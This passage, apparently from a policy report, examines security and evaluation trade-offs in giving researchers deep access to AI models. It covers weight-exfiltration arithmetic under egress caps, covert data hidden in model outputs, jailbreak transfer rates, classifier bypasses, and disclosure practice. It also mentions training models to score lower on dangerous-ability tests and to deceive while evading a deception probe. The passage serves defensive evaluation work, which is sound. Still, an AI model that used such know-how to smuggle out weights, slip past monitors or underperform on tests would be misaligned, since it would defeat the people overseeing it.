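| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | Fine-tuning in a sandbox, time-limited testing, disclosure agreements |
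| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Secure work environments, training, a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Multifactor authentication, hardware keys, security checks on evaluators |
| Access persistence | An account stays open after the evaluation | Automatic expiry, checklists for closing accounts |

RUSI treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Its main controls against weaponisation are vetting and a duty to report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, while responsibility for the contractual ones is shared.

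A rating of "high" means that a type of access is a primary way to cause the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes little. RUSI's summary mentions six types of access, but the full matrix has eight rows:

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
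| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
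| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

RUSI rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, but it calls its ratings indicative and expects to revise them.

The matrix is a useful checklist, but a host should not copy its ratings. The row for reading internals covers both activations and the weights themselves. Its high rating for theft refers to taking the weights, so it is too high for a service that returns only a few activations. The matrix also doesn't measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Queries get a high rating for safety bypass, even though anyone with a paid account can already try to get around a public model's safeguards.

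A more serious gap is that the table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although changing internals is rated "high" for that risk. Existing designs partly fill this gap. On Tinker, for example, each user trains a separate adapter, so a malicious user cannot alter the model that others use.

### One gigabyte a day

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that a limit on outgoing data (egress) could protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the servers. Anthropic adopted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 security measures described in its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

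Suppose a host limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day across all users. Copying a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days. Brown and colleagues model a thief's chance of success as (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days. If *p* is 1%, the thief's chance of copying all the weights is about 0.004%.

However, a thief can compress the weights first. Ordinary compression must keep the model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this allows compression by a factor of 16 to 100.

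| Compression | Days to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 16 times | 62.5 | 53% |
| 100 times | 10 | 90% |

The evidence for the lower figure is better. A model with 1.5 billion weights lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU after compression to 1.15 bits per weight and retraining. For Llama 3 70B, the team measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which doesn't show how well a restored model would work. The calculation also assumes the thief has already broken into the server, so it applies to a host's last line of defence.

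The same cap would severely restrict honest researchers who want raw activations, even though it is arguably too loose to stop a thief with good compression. Activations from every layer of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 4.1 megabytes per token, so a gigabyte covers only about 240 tokens, roughly one long paragraph. For a single layer, a gigabyte covers about 30,500 tokens. If the host runs a probe and returns only a four-byte score for each token, a gigabyte covers 250 million tokens.

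In the forum discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a participant thinks it reasonably likely that a company's normal outgoing traffic is about as large as its best model's weights. A separate research service with a few dozen users could cap its outgoing traffic at a much lower level than a commercial service could.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining a cap on output volume with identity checks and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Hosts can also check a model's answers for hidden data, but according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), such checks can miss a message that uses a few hundredths of a bit per token. Limits on volume protect large secrets much better than small ones, because at 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270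 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500.

### What the other controls cost research

With host-side aggregation, the host analyses the activations and returns a summary, such as a probe's score or an average. Researchers can't check the raw activations when a result looks odd, so they have to submit another job. The host also has to limit how many different summaries it returns for the same activation. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the scores from 16,384 sufficiently different probes would reveal the full activation at one of Llama's layers.

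Like a serving engine's fixed menu, an operation allowlist excludes methods nobody anticipated. A host can reduce this problem by reviewing new operations quickly, but the reviewers would need to understand both the research and how it could leak weights.

Rounding the returned numbers or adding noise to them makes them less useful to a thief. In Khilar's artificial network, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack found the correct width at every noise level tested. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores in a more structured way that specifically hides the width. With noise added, a probe that separates two very different groups of activations may still work well, but a patching experiment that looks for a small effect may miss it. If the noise changes with each request, anyone can reduce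 it by averaging repeated requests. Averaging a hundred repeats reduces the noise tenfold but uses a hundred times as much of the data allowance.

Logging discourages misuse and helps a host investigate afterwards, but it won't always reveal an attack in time. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* studied models with a public main part and a private last layer. When the owner had not retrained the public part, an attacker could recover the private layer with a small number of queries, which the paper describes as indistinguishable from legitimate use. Logging also exposes the evaluator's tests to the host.

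Isolation prevents one user from affecting or spying on another user's experiment. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. Separate machines give the strongest protection, but they remove the savings from sharing a server.

Credentials that expire automatically limit the damage when someone steals them or an evaluator forgets to close an account. RUSI cites an August 2025 incident in which attackers stole access tokens for a sales chatbot and used them to take large amounts of customer data. But expiry makes follow-up work harder. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. A host could meet both needs by keeping the old version and issuing new credentials for each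 repeat.

Contracts can also create risks for legitimate researchers. RUSI recommends prohibiting evaluators from logging data in ways that resemble distillation, but a researcher who saves a million answers for a statistical study may look much like someone distilling the model. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, reports that researchers already risk claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Several groups asked for a safe harbour, a legal protection for research done in good faith.

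### Running outside code

All these limits depend on the host's software working as intended. If outsiders can run their own code on the server, they may be able to read the weights directly. A vulnerability in vLLM shows how this can happen even when the host never agreed to run outside code.

In June 2026, NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, published a vulnerability in vLLM. Models on Hugging Face come with settings that specify, among other things, which mathematical function to use inside a layer. vLLM checked this setting with an `assert` statement, which stops a Python program if a condition is false. But Python's optimized mode skips all `assert` statements. If a server ran in that mode, an attacker with no account on it could run any code there by publishing a malicious model for the server to load. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.22.0, and Red Hat listed several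 of its own AI products as affected.

This flaw would have posed little danger to a host that loads only its own model, but much more to one that loads models at researchers' request. Hosts can reduce the danger by keeping services for outside models on separate machines from secret weights, and by running experiments without network access and with only the permissions they need. If an attacker still gets through, the egress limit becomes the main barrier to copying the weights.

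A fixed menu of operations reduces this risk because the host accepts only data. But the vLLM flaw came from a setting, which is also data, so a menu needs careful checking too.

### When the host learns the tests

RUSI's framework aims to protect the developer. Evaluators also need protection from the developer, which could train its next model on their tests if it saw them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists preserving the integrity of evaluation data among the field's unsolved problems.

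Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of tasks, and the developer has seen 30% of the tasks. If the developer trains the model to solve all the tasks in that 30%, the score rises to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer might prefer a low score. Training the model to fail those same tasks would lower the score to 28%. Either change can happen by accident, because prompts in an ordinary log can end up in a training set.

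With deeper access, evaluators may reveal more to the developer than the questions they ask. For example, an evaluator who submits a deception probe shows the developer which signal the evaluator treats as suspicious. The developer could then train a model that no longer produces the signal but still deceives.

Only the secure enclave is meant to hide the prompts from the host, and even the Gemini pilot relied partly on Google's assurances. Evaluators can also hold back some tests and use them only once, for the final measurement, but writing new tests is expensive. A host can easily promise not to keep the data, as OpenAI did for some testers of GPT-5, but such a promise is hard to verify. The host could make a stronger promise, that only what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean team will handle the tests. Members of such a team may see confidential information but take no part in competitive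 decisions. If they also did no work on training, an accidental leak would be less likely.

### Who has to trust whom

Each side must take different things on trust depending on the design. The table entries for serving engines and Tinker assume a closed model.

| Design | What the model's owner has to trust | What the researcher has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Nothing about secrecy, since the weights are public | That NDIF runs the named model and keeps users apart |
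| Serving engine with a fixed menu | The engine's code and the limits on what it returns | That the activations are genuine and the host won't reuse the prompts |
| Tinker | The screening of training data | That the host trains the model as documented and won't reuse the data |
| Developer's endpoint | The evaluator's security and honesty | That the model is the one on sale and the developer won't train on the tests |
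| Enclave | The chip maker, the machine's operator and the approved code | The same parties, and any code the researcher could not inspect |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluators' discretion, even after they leave | That the developer shows them the relevant records and redacts fairly |

Researchers could check whether a closed model's research interface runs the same model as the public product by sending both the same prompts and comparing the answers. Large differences would suggest that the models differ, but similar answers would not prove that they are the same.

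Moving an enclave like the Gemini pilot's from the developer's own machines to a neutral cloud would protect the evaluator better but expose the developer more. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack the developer might worry about. Software controlled by the machine's operator recovered all the first-layer weights of a small network, with an average error below 1%, by watching how a program in an older Intel enclave used memory. The network had only 11 inputs, so the result is only weak evidence of how practical such an attack would be on a large language model.

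An enclave and an embedded evaluator would work well together. The enclave could keep the tests secret, which an embedded evaluator can't do on a company computer. The embedded evaluator could check that the enclave runs the same model as the commercial service, which attestation alone did not establish in the Gemini pilot.

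## Do attacks found through deep access work on deployed products?

An evaluator with deep access to a model can use gradients to search for a harmful prompt, steer the model's activations until it misbehaves, or retrain it. Most customers can only send it text, so a failure an evaluator finds is a present danger to the public only if an ordinary user could reproduce it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It transfers if it also works on a system it was not made for, such as the same model behind a product's safeguards, a later checkpoint, or another developer's model. A jailbreak that transfers to one of these may fail on the others.

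### How a product differs from a research interface

| | Research interface | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Sometimes off, or the evaluator sees their scores | Classifiers check prompts and answers |
| System prompt | The evaluator's own, or none | The developer's instructions come first |
| Weights | One fixed checkpoint | The current version, sometimes stored at lower precision |
| Monitoring | The host may suspend account bans | Repeated warnings can close an account |
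| Internals | Possibly gradients, steering and retraining | Usually text only |

An optimized prompt is tuned to one exact setting, so a different system prompt may be enough to make it fail. Numerical precision could matter too. If a model's two most likely next tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.99, a small rounding difference can change which comes first, and a different first word can turn an answer into a refusal. It is unclear how often this defeats an optimized prompt. But *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) points out that GPT-4 could give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should always select the most likely token. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether a prompt works on a deployed product.

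Account monitoring limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure triggers a warning. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after ten warnings, the chance falls to about 10%, although the attacker may open another account.

A product can also have weaknesses that its model lacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave a product without triggering moderation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found these faults by testing the whole product, and tests of the model alone would have missed them.

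### From open models to commercial ones

The best-known evidence of transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper used gradients to optimize prompts on small open models, mainly Vicuna, and then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | No attack | Better of two prompts made on Vicuna | Any of four prompts |
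|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The last column is generous because it counts an attack as successful if any of the four prompts worked. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous because the team checked eight answers to each prompt. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the prompts developed on Vicuna worked so well on OpenAI's models. Even so, the attacks on commercial models didn't require access to their internals.

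Optimizing a prompt for longer did not always improve transfer. In one run, transfer improved during the first half and then declined, apparently because the prompt had become too specific to the open models. The strongest attack on a research copy may therefore not be the strongest attack on a product.

Later results were less consistent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested optimized prompts on 13 open models and found that transfer was unreliable. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to break, even with prompts optimized directly on them. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a prompt made on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. All of these targets are now old.

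*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) says that transfer is well established but that the field lacks a rigorous analysis of when and why it occurs. Angell and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They tried 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests with 20 open-weight models, sampling ten answers each time. Transfer was more likely when a jailbreak was strong on the first model and when the two models represented text similarly.

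To measure similarity, they recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt. If *G* and *G′* are the two models' sets of neighbour pairs, then

similarity = |*G* ∩ *G′*| / |*G* ∪ *G′*|.

If two models each had 100 neighbours for a prompt and 50 appeared in both sets, they would share 50 of 150 distinct neighbours, or 33%. Jailbreaks always transferred well between very similar models, and sometimes between dissimilar ones. Evaluators with access to two developers' activations could use this similarity measure to decide which other products to check first.

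Transfer also depends on which model the attacker starts with. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers, were built on 22 models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people hid instructions in material that agents would read. Attacks on the most robust of 13 models transferred at rates of 44 to 81%, while attacks on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

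The contestants attacked the agents through text, so neither contest is direct evidence about deep access. But the pattern suggests that an attack that works on a well-protected model calls for more caution than one that works on a weak model, because more products are likely to share the flaw.

### Later checkpoints

Developers regularly retrain their models, so a jailbreak may stop working before anyone reports it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how retraining affects jailbreaks, using 150 models with a billion weights each. They started with 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 datasets. They then made two versions of each resulting model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order, and sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

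A prompt counted as reliable if at least 90% of a model's responses to it were not refusals. 75.0% of reliable prompts stayed reliable when only the order of the safety examples changed, and 60.9% did when the pretraining run changed too. The most successful attack template remained the most successful in 67% of comparisons after the order changed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

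The 75% figure makes retraining look more protective than it is. Even on an unchanged model, a prompt that works 90% of the time would reach 18 successes out of 20 in only about 68% of tests. Chang and colleagues also found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 99.4% as often after a change of order and 93.1% as often after a new pretraining run. A strong jailbreak will therefore probably keep working after a minor update, but an evaluator can't assume that it will still be the best one.

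A commercial update usually changes more than the order of examples, and developers often add training against known attacks. Larger models may also behave differently. *Snare* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on base models stopped working entirely on versions with LoRA adapters. But the paper is about defeating such prompts, so its result may be weak evidence about ordinary updates.

### Products behind classifiers

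Many developers now place classifiers around their strongest models to filter harmful content, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifiers. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested attacks on a system of this kind built for research. They succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when they attacked the system directly, and on 33% when they developed the attack on a substitute system and then used it on the target.

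Commercial filters have improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's filters in which attackers looked for a single method that would get a model to answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found four such methods against the older filters, after an average of 27 hours each. Against a newer filter that checks each answer together with its question, they found one, after 100 hours. They found none against the production-grade version in more than 1,700 hours.

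The last result is encouraging, but a bounty programme tests a system only against the attackers who join. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to break an intermediate version that its participants had not fully broken. UK AISI has also found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions, for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

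The most direct evidence on deep access comes from government testing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, received versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then refine it against stronger defences while watching the classifiers' scores. They found flaws before and after deployment, and one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. Deep access can clearly help testers find attacks that matter for products. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports what share of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model also worked on the finished product, so the usual rate of transfer is unknown.

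### What a finding is evidence of

| Where the failure appears | What it shows | Who could exploit it now |
|---|---|---|
| Only under steering or after fine-tuning | An ability or tendency the model can show, or what a thief could do with the weights | Nobody who can only send text |
| With a prompt, but only when filters are off | The model depends on its filters | Someone who can also get past the filters |
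| With a prompt on the full product | A live vulnerability | Any customer |
| With the same prompt on several products | A weakness that developers share | Customers of each product |

The first row has exceptions. Amazon sells fine-tuning of its Nova models, so a failure that appears after fine-tuning could be a risk in that product. Anyone with the hardware can steer or retrain a copy of an open-weight model.

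A failure found under steering can also help an evaluator find a prompt that causes the same failure, as it did in the gender-bias audit. An evaluator who sees dangerous behaviour under steering should search for such a prompt before concluding that customers are safe. If the search fails, the evaluator should report how long they searched and what methods they used.

### Confirming a finding on the product

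An evaluator who has found a prompt through deep access can confirm it with an ordinary account:

1. Repeat the attack on the same checkpoint using text alone, to make sure it doesn't depend on steering or another special setting.
2. Send it to the product with the normal system prompt, filters and account monitoring switched on.
3. Send the harmful request without the attack. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of such requests anyway.
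4. Sample many answers. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.
5. Compare the successful answers with those of a model without safeguards.
6. Record the date, the product version and any warnings or account bans.

The fifth step matters because disguising a request can make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attack can therefore get past every filter and still produce poor advice. But developers shouldn't rely on this loss of capability, because its size varied between the two attacks and might be smaller with another.

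A flaw can look harmless when tested alone. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. The flaws initially seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI model and gained control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system, but it ran the final test on the released product. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

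Evaluators should agree on such tests with the developer first, because probing a product for harmful answers can break its usage rules.

### Disclosure, embargo and retesting

An evaluator who confirms an attack normally tells the developer privately and agrees on an embargo, which gives the developer time to fix the problem before others learn the details. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working. OpenAI and UK AISI repeated this cycle of reporting and fixing many times, with UK AISI attacking each strengthened prototype.

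Outsiders without such a partnership have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer specific ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for weapons-related attacks and require participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from discussing even fixed vulnerabilities without its consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

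Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for change, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But they also credit Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 with working better. It requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can report the same attack to other developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

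Researchers especially need permission to tell other developers about an attack when it also works on those developers' models. Under the stricter agreements, it is unclear whether a researcher who finds the same flaw in three companies' products may warn the second and third. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify all affected companies at once, as CERT/CC has long done for ordinary software. In July 2026, academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on companies choosing to respond.

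A developer can block one wording and leave the underlying weakness in place, so testers should retry the original prompt and also try new attacks of the same kind. They should also check that the filter doesn't now block harmless questions. They should repeat the tests after a major update, and Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming. Public contests can help with retesting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an arena for attacks on AI agents that has run repeatedly since late 2025, and a three-week bounty programme that tests agents in the software used for real products.

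### Does research access arm attackers?

Deep access could help an attacker avoid detection. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a malicious user and closed the account. But the institute worked with account bans switched off. If someone leaked one of its finished attacks, a criminal could use it without setting off the warnings that come from developing it. The contest results suggest such a leak could affect other companies' products too.

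On the other hand, attackers already have several ways to prepare in private. They can use open-weight models, as Zou and colleagues did. Angell and colleagues also found that training an open model to imitate another model's harmless answers made attacks transfer better between them, and this training requires no special access to the target. Ordinary queries can also be enough, and RUSI's high rating for them reflects this. Research involving a contributor to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

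Deep access also helps defenders find problems sooner. UK AISI says its work with Anthropic and OpenAI required such access, and believes that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger as a result. Both companies and the institute have an interest in presenting the work as a success, but Anthropic's redesign and OpenAI's one-day fix are concrete benefits. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also considers bounty programmes useful for finding such flaws.

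For closed models, the case for giving vetted testers deep access outweighs the case against it, because the developer can fix what they find and limit who sees the details. The case for access is weaker for open-weight models, since a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It is also weaker when a nondisclosure agreement keeps testers from warning other affected developers, because an attacker could find the same flaw while those developers' products are still vulnerable.
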